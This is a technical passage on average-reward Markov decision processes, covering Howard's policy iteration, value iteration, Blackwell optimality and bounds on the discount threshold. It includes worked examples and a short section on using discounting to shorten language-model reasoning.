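Howard proves the formula by subtracting one policy's evaluation equations from the other's. The result has the same form as the evaluation equations, with the improvements in place of the rewards, so the difference in gain must be the stationary average of the improvements. The formula also follows from the discounted one in the previous section if we multiply by $1-\gamma$ and let γ approach 1. Iwamoto (1973), in *Average Reward Markovian Decision Processes in the Completely Ergodic Case*, extends the improvement step to general state spaces. Iwamoto assumes that the bias equation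 has a suitable solution for every stationary policy, and that the effect of the starting state on each such policy's chain decays at a geometric rate.

The calculation doesn't require $B$ to come from the improvement step, so the formula compares any two policies. As with discounted values, the method can therefore stop only at a best policy, which here means one with the highest gain.

The method stops because it can never return to an earlier policy. An improvement in a state that $B$ visits only for a while leaves the gain unchanged, because $\mu_B$ gives that state no weight. But it raises the values of transient states relative to the recurrent ones, by the size of each improvement times the expected number of visits. Every round therefore raises either the gain or, at the same gain, some of the values. Without the rule about ties, the method could switch between two equally good actions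 forever.

### Howard's machine-repair example

Howard's 1964 paper covers semi-Markov processes, in which the time between moves (the holding time) is random and may depend on the state and the action. If $\tau$ is the mean time spent in a state per visit and $q$ is what the process earns there per unit of time, the evaluation equation becomes

$$h(s) + g\,\tau(s) = q(s)\,\tau(s) + \sum_{s'} P(s,s')\,h(s').$$

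This equation depends on the holding times only through their means. Two repair crews with the same average repair time and earning rate are therefore equivalent in the long run, no matter how much one crew's repair times vary.

In the example, a machine is either working or broken. The manager chooses between normal and expensive maintenance when it is working, and between an inside and an outside crew when it is broken.

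| State | Action | Mean time in state | Earnings per unit time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating | Normal maintenance | 1/5 | 6 |
| Operating | Expensive maintenance | 1/2 | 4 |
| Out of order | Inside crew | 1/4 | −3 |
| Out of order | Outside crew | 1/7 | −5 |

The inside crew costs 1 per unit time and the outside crew costs 1.5. The rest of each negative figure is a 0.5 charge for restarting the machine, spread over the repair time.

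Howard starts with the action that earns most per unit time in each state, which means normal maintenance and the inside crew. With the out-of-order state as reference, the equations are

$$h + \tfrac15 g = \tfrac65, \qquad \tfrac14 g = -\tfrac34 + h,$$

and the solution is $g = 1$, $h = 1$. For the improvement step, Howard divides by the holding time and compares $q + \frac{1}{\tau}\big[\sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)h(s') - h(s)\big]$. While the machine is operating, this is 6 − 5 = 1 for normal maintenance and 4 − 2 = 2 for expensive maintenance. When it is out of order, the inside crew scores −3 + 4 = 1 and the outside crew −5 + 7 = 2. Both decisions change.

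The new policy has a gain of 2. Its relative value is again 1, so all four test quantities are the same as before and the next round changes nothing. The gain formula, with time in place of steps, gives the same answer because both improvements are 1 and their weighted average is therefore 1.

With only four policies, we can check the result directly. The gains are 1 for the starting policy, 1.42 if only the crew changes, 1.67 if only the maintenance changes, and 2 if both change. The starting policy, which chooses the highest earning rate in each state, is the worst of the four. Expensive maintenance earns less per unit time than normal maintenance, but it earns 2 before each breakdown instead of 1.2. The outside crew costs more per hour but slightly less per repair (0.71 compared with 0.75) because it finishes sooner.

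Howard also tried a test that isn't divided by the holding time, $(q-g)\tau + \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)h(s')$. Both tests lead to a policy with the highest gain, but sometimes through different intermediate policies. In a process with one state and three actions, with earning rates of 3, 2 and 1 and mean times of 1, 3 and 8, the original test moves from the third action to the first in one round. The alternative takes two rounds, moving to the second action and then to the first. In another example, where only the reward on the way to an absorbing state matters, the alternative is quicker. Howard left open the question of when to use each test. If every step takes the same time, the two tests always pick the same actions.

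### Several recurrent classes

If a policy has several recurrent classes, its gain may vary with the start and its relative values have a free constant for each class. Evaluation then takes two equations,

$$g = Pg, \qquad g + h = r + Ph,$$

and we set $h$ to zero in one state of each class.

The old improvement test can now fail. In the stay-or-switch process, the policy that always stays has a gain of 1 in A and 0 in B. From B, the test compares $h(B)$ for staying with $h(A)$ for switching, and both numbers are arbitrary. If we set both to zero, they tie and the method stops, although switching would raise B's gain from 0 to 1.

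The multichain version of the method therefore compares gains before it compares values. In each state, it finds the actions with the highest expected gain at the next state, $\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,g(s')$. Among those, it picks the one with the largest $r(s,a) + \sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,h(s')$. In B, switching leads to a gain of 1 and staying leads to a gain of 0, so the agent switches. The new policy has a gain of 1 from both states and relative values of 0 in A and −1 in B, and the next round does not change it.

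No state's gain can fall under this rule. The new policy $B$ moves, on average, to states whose old gain is at least that of the current state, so $P_Bg_A \ge g_A$. Within a recurrent class of $B$, both sides have the same stationary average, so they are equal and the old gain is constant across the class. The earlier proof then shows that the class's new gain is at least its old one. From a transient state, the expected old gain cannot fall on the way to a recurrent class, so the new gain is at least as high there too.

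To be sure of stopping, the method also has to be consistent from one round to the next about which states it gives a value of zero. Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, do this for processes without randomness, where every recurrent class is a cycle. They put the states in a fixed order and set the value to zero in the first state of each cycle. They prove that wherever the gain stays the same, the value doesn't fall, and that it rises if the action has changed, so no policy can come up twice.

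The optimal gain and values satisfy equations with the same two stages:

$$g^*(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,g^*(s'), \qquad g^*(s) + h(s) = \max_{a}\Big[r(s,a) + \sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,h(s')\Big],$$

where the second maximum covers only the actions that attain the first. Schweitzer and Federgruen, in *The Functional Equations of Undiscounted Markov Renewal Programming*, show that the solutions for $h$ are unique up to a certain number of constants, and that some of these constants are independent only locally. For example, suppose that A and B both pay 1 per step and that switching costs 0.5. Staying is optimal in both states, so there are two classes and two constants. But if $h(A)$ exceeded $h(B)$ by more than 0.5, switching from B would beat staying and the equation would fail. We can therefore choose the two constants freely only as long as they differ by no more than the fee.

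### Value iteration

Policy iteration solves a system of linear equations in every round, which is expensive when there are many states. Value iteration avoids this by working out the best total reward for longer and longer horizons. If $v_n(s)$ is the highest expected total with $n$ steps left, then

$$v_{n+1}(s) = \max_a\Big[r(s,a) + \sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,v_n(s')\Big].$$

For the machine whose operator sees its state, starting from $v_0 = 0$, the totals rise by 4 (running) and 2.9 (in the shop) in the first round, by 3.89 and 3.23 in the second, and by 3.82 and 3.43 in the third. The optimal gain, 3.725, always lies between the smallest and the largest increase. Averaging the increases over the stationary distribution of the policy that attains the maxima gives that policy's gain, so its gain, and therefore the optimal gain, is at least the smallest increase. The same averaging shows that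 no policy's gain can exceed the largest. The gap between the smallest and largest increases shrinks to 60% of its size in each round and is about 0.01 after ten rounds, so we can stop once it is small enough.

Howard conjectured that $v_n - ng^*$ generally converges, as it does here. Brown's *On the Iterative Method of Dynamic Programming on a Finite Space* (1965) showed that it can instead oscillate forever with a fixed period. In one of his examples, the only policy that is best for every horizon keeps alternating between two rules.

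A small process behaves in the same way. It has the two alternating states with rewards 1 and 0, plus a starting state from which the agent enters one of them. Entering at the state with reward 1 gives no immediate reward, while entering at the state with reward 0 gives an immediate reward of ¼. If the number of steps left after entry is odd, the first entrance is better by ¾. If it is even, both entrances give the same later total, so the second is better by ¼. Value iteration therefore switches between the entrances every round. Policy iteration picks the first entrance by a margin of ¼, because the bias averages over the odd and even cases.

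The oscillation has little effect on long-run reward if we choose the right stationary policy. Brown proves that some stationary policy has the same gain as the best policy for every horizon, and that its total reward never falls behind by more than a constant. But it is difficult to find such a policy from the results of value iteration. Schweitzer and Federgruen (1977), in *The Asymptotic Behavior of Undiscounted Value Iteration in Markov Decision Problems*, explain that if $v_n - ng^*$ converges, any policy that attains the maxima for large $n$ has the highest gain. They cite an example by Lanery in which convergence fails and the policies that attain the maxima don't have the highest gain.

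Schweitzer and Federgruen also show that $v_n - ng^*$ converges for every $v_0$ if and only if some highest-gain policy, possibly randomized, is aperiodic and keeps returning to every state that is recurrent under any deterministic highest-gain policy. If no such policy exists, $v_n - ng^*$ settles into a repeating pattern whose possible length depends only on the structure of the highest-gain policies.

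Randomization matters in this condition because it can remove periodicity. Suppose an agent on a circle of three points moves clockwise or anticlockwise at each step, and every move earns the same reward. Every deterministic policy ends in a loop of two or three steps, so it is periodic. An agent that tosses a coin to choose its direction can return to its starting point after two or three steps. These numbers have no common divisor above 1, so the policy is aperiodic. It also visits all three points, so value iteration converges.

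When the condition fails, we can apply the aperiodicity transformation. It makes the process lazy, so that at each step the process stays where it is with probability $1-\theta$ and otherwise moves as before, with the same rewards per step. The new transition matrix, $(1-\theta)I + \theta P$, has the same stationary distributions as $P$, so every policy keeps its gain. Relative values are multiplied by $1/\theta$, which doesn't affect which policies are best. Since the process can now stay in any state for a step, no policy is periodic. With $\theta = 1/2$, value iteration chooses the first entrance to the alternating pair from the second round on. However, the transformation slows convergence when it isn't needed. For the machine, the gap between the increases would shrink to 80% of its previous size each round instead of 60%.

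$v_n$ also keeps growing, so a program ends up comparing huge numbers that are almost equal. If the optimal gain is constant, relative value iteration solves this by subtracting the value of a reference state from all the values after each round. With the shop as the reference state, the value of the running state goes through 1.1, 1.76 and 2.16 towards 2.75, and the amount subtracted goes through 2.9, 3.23 and 3.43 towards the gain. The subtraction doesn't change which actions are chosen, so it doesn't fix the problem of periodicity.

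Under a stronger condition, we can solve the average-reward problem exactly by discounting, with a discount factor that need not be close to 1. Iwamoto assumes that there is a state $z$ to which every action leads with probability at least $\alpha$, whatever the current state. The modified process removes this guaranteed $\alpha$ from the probability of moving to $z$ and divides all the remaining probabilities by $1-\alpha$. If $V$ is its optimal discounted value at the discount factor $1-\alpha$, then

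$$\alpha V(z) + V(s) = \max_a\Big[r(s,a) + \sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,V(s')\Big].$$

This is the average-reward equation for the original process, with $g^* = \alpha V(z)$ and $h = V$. For instance, the machine is running at the next step with probability at least 0.3, whichever state it is in now. If action *a* is the only one available, the modified process has values of 10 and 0 at a discount factor of 0.7, so the gain is 0.3 × 10 = 3, as it should be.

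### How many rounds policy iteration needs

The method never repeats a policy, so the number of rounds is at most the number of policies, which is exponential in the number of states. In practice it takes far fewer. *Lower Bound on Howard Policy Iteration for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Asadi, Chatterjee and de Raaij, 2025) cites an experimental comparison by Ali Dasdan in which the method performed well against other algorithms. But John Fearnley proved in 2010, using a family of processes with random transitions, that it can take exponentially many rounds in the worst case.

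For processes without randomness, the question stayed open much longer. Such a process is a graph with a reward on each edge, and the best policy leads to the cycle with the highest average reward. Thomas Hansen conjectured in 2012 that the number of rounds is at most the number of edges. The construction by Asadi and colleagues is consistent with this. For example, Howard's method takes 82 rounds on the version with 20 states and 155 edges. Ten of the states have loops, each with a slightly higher reward than the last, and the other ten form a "deceleration lane" with larger rewards that the agent can collect only once. Each round lengthens the policy's path through the lane by one state. The method finds the next loop only when the path can't get any longer, and then it has to start again in the lane.

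In September 2026, Zhong and Ye refuted the conjecture. They constructed deterministic processes with at most four actions per state on which policy iteration takes exponentially many rounds. The states of each process form two groups, and the cycle that the current policy follows represents a binary number. Policy iteration copies the number from the first group to the second, where the corresponding cycle gives slightly more reward. It then writes the next number in the first group, where the cycle gives slightly more again. Each of these cycles takes three rounds to establish, and the method counts through the binary numbers one at a time. In a process with 880 states and 2,860 state-action pairs, every state still has less than half its optimal gain after more than six million rounds.

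This example needs rewards whose number of digits grows in proportion to the number of states. Zhong and Ye prove that the number of rounds is polynomial in the number of states and actions if the rewards are nonnegative integers with at most logarithmically many digits. According to Asadi and colleagues, Loff and Skomra showed in 2024 that the method also takes polynomial time on deterministic processes after small random changes to the rewards, though some examples remain slow after such changes when transitions are random.

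Changing fewer actions per round can be much faster. Howard had already noted that the average-reward problem is also the linear program of finding the smallest $g$ for which some $h$ satisfies $g + h(s) \ge r(s,a) + \sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,h(s')$ for every state and action. Under George Dantzig's rule for solving linear programs, each round changes only the action that offers the largest improvement in any state, before reevaluating the policy. Zhong and Ye prove that a version of this rule, which compares gains before values, needs only polynomially many rounds on any deterministic average-reward process, however large the rewards are. They describe the difference as a "price" of algorithmic anarchy, because Howard's method chooses the best change for each state without considering the changes in other states.

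We can also solve these deterministic problems by discounting. Ian Post and Yinyu Ye proved in 2015 that Dantzig's rule takes polynomially many rounds on deterministic discounted processes, with a bound that doesn't depend on γ. Zhong and Ye point out that we can therefore find a policy with the highest gain by running Dantzig's rule on the discounted version with γ close enough to 1.

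## Which policies are best when the discount factor is close to one

So far we have kept the policy fixed as γ approached 1. But the policy that solves a discounted problem may change with γ. To find a policy with the highest gain by discounting, as Zhong and Ye suggest for deterministic processes, we need the best policy to stop changing once γ is high enough, and we need to know how high that is.

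### Blackwell's theorem

David Blackwell proved in 1962 that in a finite process, some stationary policy has the highest discounted value from every state for all γ close enough to 1. Such a policy is now called Blackwell optimal, though according to Sladký, Blackwell himself just called it optimal.

The proof of the theorem compares two deterministic policies from a fixed starting state. Each policy's discounted value is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so the difference between the two values is too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero at only finitely many points. The policy with the higher value can therefore change only finitely many times as γ rises from 0 to 1.

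A finite process has finitely many pairs of deterministic policies and finitely many starting states, so it has finitely many of these crossing points. Let $\bar\gamma$ be the largest one below 1. Above $\bar\gamma$, no two policies change order from any starting state. A deterministic policy that is optimal at some γ above $\bar\gamma$ therefore stays optimal as γ increases toward 1.

The proof makes no assumption about recurrent classes, but it requires finitely many policies. Suppose the decision-maker picks a number $x$ between 0 and 1 and receives a reward of $-x^2/2$ now, $x$ at the next step, and zero afterwards. The discounted value is $\gamma x - x^2/2$, which is highest at $x = \gamma$. The best choice is different for every $\gamma$, so no choice is Blackwell optimal.

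A Blackwell-optimal policy π also has the highest gain. For any other stationary policy π′ and any state $s$,

$$(1-\gamma)V_\gamma^{\pi}(s) \ge (1-\gamma)V_\gamma^{\pi'}(s)$$

for all γ close enough to 1, and in the limit this becomes $g^\pi(s) \ge g^{\pi'}(s)$.

Brown University's notes illustrate the change of policy with a queue. A single server handles two types of customer, one of which pays more, and it can't interrupt a job once it has started. The server always takes a high-paying customer if one is waiting. If only low-paying customers are waiting, it can serve one of them or stay idle in case a high-paying customer arrives. At a high interest rate it may be best never to serve the low-paying customers, because each one risks delaying a better payment. At a low enough interest rate it is best to serve everyone. A delay now costs little, and the server has time to get to all the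 customers eventually. (This queue can grow without limit, so the theorem doesn't cover it, but it has a Blackwell-optimal policy anyway.)

### Policies with the same gain

A policy with the highest gain need not be Blackwell optimal. Suppose that from a starting state two actions lead to the same place, which pays 1 at every step forever. One action pays 5 on the way and the other pays nothing. Both have a gain of 1. Their discounted values are

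$$5 + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma},$$

so passing up the 5 is a mistake at every discount factor. The gain doesn't register this mistake because the scaled difference is $5(1-\gamma)$, which tends to zero.

Blackwell also defined a weaker property than optimality. He called a policy nearly optimal if the difference between its discounted value and the best possible value tends to zero as γ approaches 1. Passing up the 5 is not nearly optimal either, since the difference is always 5. If the second action instead paid the 5 one step late, its value would be $5(1-\gamma)$ below the best possible value, so it would be nearly optimal but still worse at every γ below 1.

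### Comparing the series term by term

In 1969, Arthur Veinott arranged these distinctions into a hierarchy. Near γ = 1, the discounted value of each policy follows the Laurent series from earlier, whose first two terms are the gain and the bias. The better of two policies there is the one with the larger gain. If the gains are equal, it is the one with the larger bias, and if those are equal too, we compare the next terms, and so on.

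Formally, for $d = -1, 0, 1, \ldots$, a policy π* is $d$-sensitive optimal if

$$\liminf_{\gamma\to 1}\;\frac{V_\gamma^{\pi^*}(s) - V_\gamma^{\pi}(s)}{(1-\gamma)^d} \;\ge\; 0$$

for every policy π and every state $s$. With $d=-1$ the division turns into multiplication by $1-\gamma$, and the condition says that π* has the highest gain. With $d = 0$ it says that π* is nearly optimal, which means that it has the largest bias among the policies with the highest gain. A policy that passes the test for every $d$ is Blackwell optimal.

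Ties can last for many terms. Suppose one action leads to rewards of 1, −2 and 1 over three steps, another pays nothing, and both end in a state that pays nothing. The first is worth

$$1 - 2\gamma + \gamma^2 = (1-\gamma)^2,$$

which is positive for every γ below 1, so the first action is Blackwell optimal. But both actions have a gain of 0 and a bias of 0, and they also tie at $d = 1$. Only at $d=2$ does the first one win. The rewards 1, −3, 3, −1 give $(1-\gamma)^3$, and each further state can prolong the tie by one term.

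In a process with $n$ states, $d = n-2$ is always enough. Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz (2025), in *Thresholds for Sensitive Optimality and Blackwell Optimality in Stochastic Games*, credit this result to Veinott. The example with rewards 1, −2 and 1 has four states and needs $d = 2$, so the bound can't be lowered in general. Sladký proves a slightly weaker version, and his proof shows why finitely many terms are enough. After the bias, each term of a policy's series is the previous one multiplied by the same matrix, $-H$. Since the terms are vectors in $n$ dimensions, the later ones are linear combinations of the earlier ones. If changing an action makes no difference to enough terms in a row, it therefore makes no difference to any of them.

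Long ties also need large rewards. Prolonging a tie to $(1-\gamma)^{10}$ in this way requires a reward of 252. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026) show in *Sharper Bounds on the Thresholds for Sensitive and Blackwell Optimality* that, for deterministic processes with whole-number rewards of absolute value at most $W$, going up to some $d$ of order $\sqrt{n(1+\log W)}$ is enough. This is far below $n-2$ when $n$ is large and $W$ is small.

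Sladký proves that every level of the hierarchy also has an equivalent without discounting. For $d=0$, we compare the total rewards of two policies after 1 step, 2 steps, 3 steps and so on, and take the long-run average of the difference. The averaging is necessary when neither policy stays ahead at every horizon, as with the two entrances to the alternating pair of states in the discussion of value iteration. There, the first entrance has an average lead of ¼.

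### How close to one is close enough

Some algorithms find a Blackwell-optimal policy directly. One solves three linear programs at each of $n+1$ stages, and another solves a linear program in which every number is a Laurent series. Grand-Clément and Petrik know of no public implementation of either. They propose solving a single discounted problem instead, since good software for that already exists. Its discount factor γ has to exceed the Blackwell threshold, the smallest value above which every discount-optimal policy is Blackwell optimal.

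The threshold is 0 for the machine whose operator sees its state, because the operator's choice doesn't affect breakdowns or repairs, so the best action is the one with the larger immediate reward. In Naik and colleagues' example with two routes, where the right-hand route gives a reward of 2 after a delay, the threshold is about 0.84.

It can also be as close to 1 as we like, even with two states and no randomness. In Grand-Clément and Petrik's example, the decision-maker can stay put and earn nothing, or pay 1 now and earn ε at every later step. Paying is worth

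$$-1 + \frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

which is positive exactly when γ is above $1/(1+\varepsilon)$. For ε = 0.01 the threshold is about 0.990, and for ε = 0.001 it is about 0.999. In terms of the interest rate $\rho = (1-\gamma)/\gamma$, the rule is to invest when the return ε exceeds ρ.

So any bound on the threshold must depend on how finely the rewards and probabilities can vary, not only on the number of states and actions. Grand-Clément and Petrik show that this is still true if the process is weakly communicating.

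The investment example also shows that accurate values don't guarantee the right policy. At γ = 0.985 the best scaled discounted value is 0 and the optimal gain is 0.01, so the estimate is off by only 0.01. But the discount-optimal policy stays put forever and has a gain of 0.

### When the best policy changes more than once

Grand-Clément and Petrik give an example in which the threshold differs from the discount factor above which one particular Blackwell-optimal policy stays optimal. The decision-maker chooses once among three streams of reward, each followed by zeros.

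| Action | Rewards | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $a_2$ | 0, 6, −8 | $6\gamma - 8\gamma^2$ |
| $a_3$ | 0, 8/3, −16/9 | $\tfrac83\gamma - \tfrac{16}{9}\gamma^2$ |

Action $a_1$ is optimal up to γ = ¼, $a_2$ is better between ¼ and ½, and $a_1$ is optimal again from ½ onwards. But the value of $a_3$ peaks at 1 when γ = ¾, where $a_3$ is also optimal, although its undiscounted total is only 8/9 and it is not Blackwell optimal. The Blackwell threshold is therefore ¾ rather than ½.

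Grand-Clément and Petrik report that earlier work, including Dewanto and Gallagher's, overlooked the distinction. The distinction rarely matters in exact arithmetic. When γ is large enough that a Blackwell-optimal policy stays optimal from there on, any policy that isn't Blackwell optimal can tie with it only at isolated discount factors, by the earlier argument about crossing points. Someone who picked γ at random between ½ and 1 would almost certainly miss ¾. The distinction matters more for programs that compute values approximately. At γ = 0.74, $a_3$ is worth 0.9998, and a program with a tolerance of 0.001 could easily choose it.

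Grand-Clément and Petrik also note that all Blackwell-optimal policies stay optimal from the same discount factor onward. The discounted values of these policies agree for every γ near 1. Those values are ratios of polynomials in γ, and two such ratios that agree at infinitely many points agree everywhere.

The best policy can change any number of times as the discount factor γ rises toward 1. Grand-Clément and Petrik construct processes with only two policies, where the better policy switches at whatever discount factors we choose. One action gives a reward of 1 and stops. The other gives a stream of rewards whose discounted value is a polynomial in γ, and we can choose the rewards so that this polynomial crosses 1 at, say, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Someone who solved this problem at 0.65, 0.7 and 0.75 would get the same policy each time and might conclude that it stays best as γ approaches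 1, but the other policy is better above 0.8.

### Bounding the threshold

To get a guarantee, we need a bound on how close to 1 the last crossing point can be. Grand-Clément and Petrik get one from the theory of polynomials. If two policies have equal values at some γ, multiplying out the denominators gives a polynomial equation $p(\gamma) = 0$ of degree at most $N = 2n-1$. Both denominators are zero at γ = 1, since $I - P$ has no inverse, so 1 is also a root of $p$. If all probabilities and rewards are fractions with a common denominator $m$, multiplying by a power of $m$ makes the coefficients of $p$ integers.

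Two different roots of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients can't be too close together. Grand-Clément and Petrik use a 1979 theorem by Siegfried Rump, which gives a minimum distance in terms of the degree and the sum $L$ of the absolute values of the coefficients. The crossing point must be at least this far from 1, so

$$1 - \gamma_{\mathrm{Bw}} > \frac{1}{2N^{N/2+2}(L+1)^N}, \qquad L = 2n\,r_\infty\, m^{2n}\, 4^n,$$

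where $\gamma_{\mathrm{Bw}}$ is the Blackwell threshold and $r_\infty$ is the largest numerator among the rewards. This was the first general method for finding a policy with the highest gain by discounting that needed no assumption about recurrent classes.

The bound is very loose. In the investment example with ε = 0.01, multiplying all rewards by 100 makes them whole numbers, so the decision-maker pays 100 and then earns 1 per step. The actual threshold corresponds to a horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ of 101 steps, but the bound gives about 25 trillion. The number of digits in the bound grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, so linear programming can still solve the discounted problem in polynomial time. But the bound is useless for value iteration, because the number of rounds that method needs is roughly proportional to the horizon.

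Later papers greatly reduced this horizon. Gaubert and colleagues estimated the coefficients more carefully and used a bound that only needs to separate a root from 1, rather than from every other root. For deterministic processes with whole-number rewards of size at most $W$, they obtain a horizon of at most $24W\binom{2n}{n}$, which is 14,400 steps in the investment example.

Allamigeon and colleagues simplify the polynomials. A policy is optimal if no change of action in a single state improves it, so they need only compare policies that differ in one state. This lowers the polynomials' degree from $2n-1$ to $n-1$. They also replace γ with the interest rate ρ, so that the limit is at ρ = 0, and use Cauchy's bound, which states that if the coefficients are integers of absolute value at most $K$, every positive root is at least $1/(2K)$.

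Cauchy's bound is easy to check. Divide the polynomial by a power of ρ if necessary, so that its constant term is not zero. The constant term is then at least 1 in size. If ρ is below $1/(2K)$, the remaining terms add up to less than

$$K\rho + K\rho^2 + K\rho^3 + \cdots = \frac{K\rho}{1-\rho} < 1,$$

so they can't cancel it. In the investment example the resulting bound on $1/\rho$ is 1,200, compared with an actual value of 100.

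Gaubert and colleagues had also used a more advanced method, based on a quantity called the Mahler measure. Allamigeon and colleagues found that the number-theoretic result it relied on was missing a condition. The bound from their corrected version is never better than Cauchy's for processes with random transitions, but it is the best known for some deterministic processes.

### Why randomness raises the threshold

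How far the Blackwell threshold can be from 1 depends heavily on whether the process involves chance. Let $M$ be the common denominator of the transition probabilities, so that $M=1$ for a deterministic process, and let $\rho_{\mathrm{Bw}}$ be the interest rate at the threshold, where the horizon is $1 + 1/\rho_{\mathrm{Bw}}$. The table gives the bounds that Allamigeon and colleagues prove.

| Transitions | $1/\rho_{\mathrm{Bw}}$ is never more than | For some processes it is at least |
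|---|---|---|
| Random | $4WM^{n-1}\binom{n+1}{\lfloor (n+1)/2\rfloor}$ | $(2W-1)M^{n-1}$ |
| Deterministic | $4W\binom{n+1}{\min\{\bar d+4,\,\lfloor (n+1)/2\rfloor\}}$, with $\bar d$ of order $\sqrt{n(1+\log W)}$ | $W\exp\!\big(c\,(n\log n)^{1/3}\big)$ |

Here $c$ is a positive constant, and the deterministic examples in the last column exist for infinitely many values of $n$ for each $W$.

The process behind the lower bound for random transitions is a harder version of the investment example. The decision-maker starts at the bottom of a ladder and can stay there for nothing or pay $2W-1$ to try to climb. Each of the $n-1$ rungs has a success probability of $1/M$, and any failure sends the decision-maker back to the bottom. The top pays 1 per step forever, which is worth about $1/\rho$ at an interest rate of $\rho$. An attempt succeeds with probability $1/M^{n-1}$, so it is worth the cost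 only if $1/\rho$ is at least about $(2W-1)M^{n-1}$.

With ten states, a cost of 1 and a 10% chance at each rung, $1/\rho_{\mathrm{Bw}}$ is about a billion. The upper bound for processes of this size is about 1,850 times larger. The two bounds depend on $M$ in the same way and differ mainly because of the binomial coefficient, which roughly doubles with each additional state.

Staying at the bottom has a gain of 0, and trying until success has a gain of 1. So in this example, a horizon below the threshold leads to a policy with a suboptimal long-run average, which is a more serious error than missing a fine distinction in Veinott's hierarchy.

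When transitions are deterministic, a high threshold requires a different construction. Suppose an agent can either go round a loop of states, with a reward at each step, or stay put for zero reward. The loop is worth taking when the sum of its discounted rewards is positive, and this sum is a polynomial in γ whose coefficients are the rewards. If the rewards are small whole numbers, the highest possible threshold depends on how close to 1 such a polynomial can have a root below 1. For example, a loop with a reward of −1 at each of ten steps and then +1 at each of eleven has a gain of 1/21, but an agent that maximizes discounted value won't enter it unless γ is above about 0.991.

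Allamigeon and colleagues use much more elaborate polynomials to prove their lower bound. For a fixed $W$, the logarithm of $1/\rho_{\mathrm{Bw}}$ can grow as fast as $(n\log n)^{1/3}$ but no faster than $\sqrt{n}\log n$. They expect that finding the exact growth rate will require progress on a difficult problem about polynomials.

If we only want the highest gain, a deterministic process needs a far shorter horizon. Uri Zwick and Mike Paterson proved in 1996 that

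$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} \;\ge\; 8Wn^3$$

is enough. We can see where the cube comes from by using the rule that the horizon has to be long compared with the difference in bias divided by the difference in gain. In a deterministic process every policy ends in a cycle of at most $n$ steps, so its gain is a fraction with a denominator of at most $n$. Two different fractions of this kind differ by at least $1/n^2$. The biases differ by an amount of order $Wn$ at most, and dividing one by the other gives $Wn^3$. Allamigeon and colleagues obtain the same order with a constant about twelve times smaller.

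For the loop with 21 states, $8Wn^3$ is about 74,000 steps, while the problem needs only about 111. This is a large overestimate, but a computer can run 74,000 steps of value iteration on such a small problem in well under a second. The estimate also shows how close to 1 the discount factor has to be, which Zhong and Ye's method leaves open.

Allamigeon and colleagues give the first bound on the horizon needed to achieve the highest gain when transitions are random and there can be any number of recurrent classes. The bound still contains the factor $M^{n-1}$, which the ladder shows is unavoidable.

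The thresholds also exist for some problems in which the decision-maker doesn't know the transition probabilities exactly. Grand-Clément and Petrik consider a decision-maker who knows only that the probabilities for each action lie in a certain set, and who plans for the worst case. If each set has finitely many corners, the worst case is always at a corner, so there are only finitely many combinations of policies and corners to compare, and the proof of Blackwell's theorem still works.

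### Shorter reasoning in language models

A recent application uses the order of Veinott's hierarchy to train language models. Many models solve mathematics problems by writing out their reasoning before the answer, and each token (a word or part of a word) takes time and costs money. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) treats each token as a step in a decision process. The model gets a reward of 1 at the end if its answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

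Suppose that a policy answers correctly with probability $p$, and that its correct answers take $L$ steps on average. Its discounted value, averaged over the questions, is

$$J_\gamma = p\,\big[1 - (1-\gamma)(L-1)\big] + R, \qquad |R| \le \tfrac12 (H-1)(H-2)(1-\gamma)^2,$$

where $H$ is the maximum number of steps. The gain is zero for every policy, because all rewards stop when the answer ends. The next term to compare is $p$, the accuracy, and only then does the length matter. A Blackwell-optimal policy therefore has the highest accuracy available, and among the policies with that accuracy it has the shortest correct answers.

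This holds even if the model can represent only some policies, provided there are finitely many of them. Averaging over questions gives each policy a single score, so two policies can be compared even when one is better from some starting states and worse from others.

If the discount factor is too low, a less accurate policy can still have the higher discounted value. In Ayoub and colleagues' example, one policy always succeeds, in three or four steps, while another takes only two steps and succeeds with probability $p$. If $p$ is 0.8 and the reliable policy is equally likely to take three or four steps, the quick one has the higher discounted value whenever γ is below about 0.86. Reasoning traces are much longer, so γ has to be much closer to 1. At γ = 0.9999, making correct answers 100 tokens shorter raises the discounted value by about 1%, so a policy that shortens them this much but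 loses less than 1% of its correct answers would still have a higher discounted value.

Ayoub and colleagues discounted only the correctness reward and counted only reasoning tokens towards the discount, so the model had no incentive to cut the formatting or the final answer. Discounting shortens responses, so they generated more of them in the discounted runs to keep the total number of training tokens comparable. On GSM8K and MATH, two standard sets of mathematics problems, the discounted models wrote substantially shorter responses and matched the accuracy of models trained without discounting. They expect that shortening the reasoning past some point, which depends on the model and the problem, will reduce accuracy.

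## Infinitely many states: when the limit fails and which conditions restore it

In a finite process, the policy with the highest discounted value stops changing once γ is close enough to 1. A queue with no length limit has infinitely many states and therefore infinitely many policies, and the best one may keep changing as γ approaches 1. Policies that are optimal under discounting can then have a poor long-run average reward, even when γ is very close to 1.

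### An agent that waits forever

The states are 1, 2, 3, and so on. In state $i$ the agent can move to state $i+1$ and receive no reward for that step, or stop and receive a reward of $1-1/i$ at every step from then on.

Starting from state 1, a policy that stops in state $i$ has a scaled discounted value of $\gamma^{i-1}(1-1/i)$. Stopping one state later multiplies this value by $\gamma i^2/(i^2-1)$, which exceeds 1 when $i$ is below $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma}$. The best state to stop in is therefore near $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma}$.

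| $\gamma$ | Best state to stop in | Scaled discounted value | Gain of that policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10 or 11 | 0.822 | 0.900 or 0.909 |
| 0.9999 | 100 or 101 | 0.980 | 0.990 |
| 0.999999 | 1,000 or 1,001 | 0.998 | 0.999 |

The scaled value and the gain both tend to 1. Some policies have gains arbitrarily close to 1, but none has a gain of exactly 1. In any state, moving on becomes the best action once γ is high enough, so the discount-optimal policies converge, state by state, to the policy of never stopping, which has a gain of 0.

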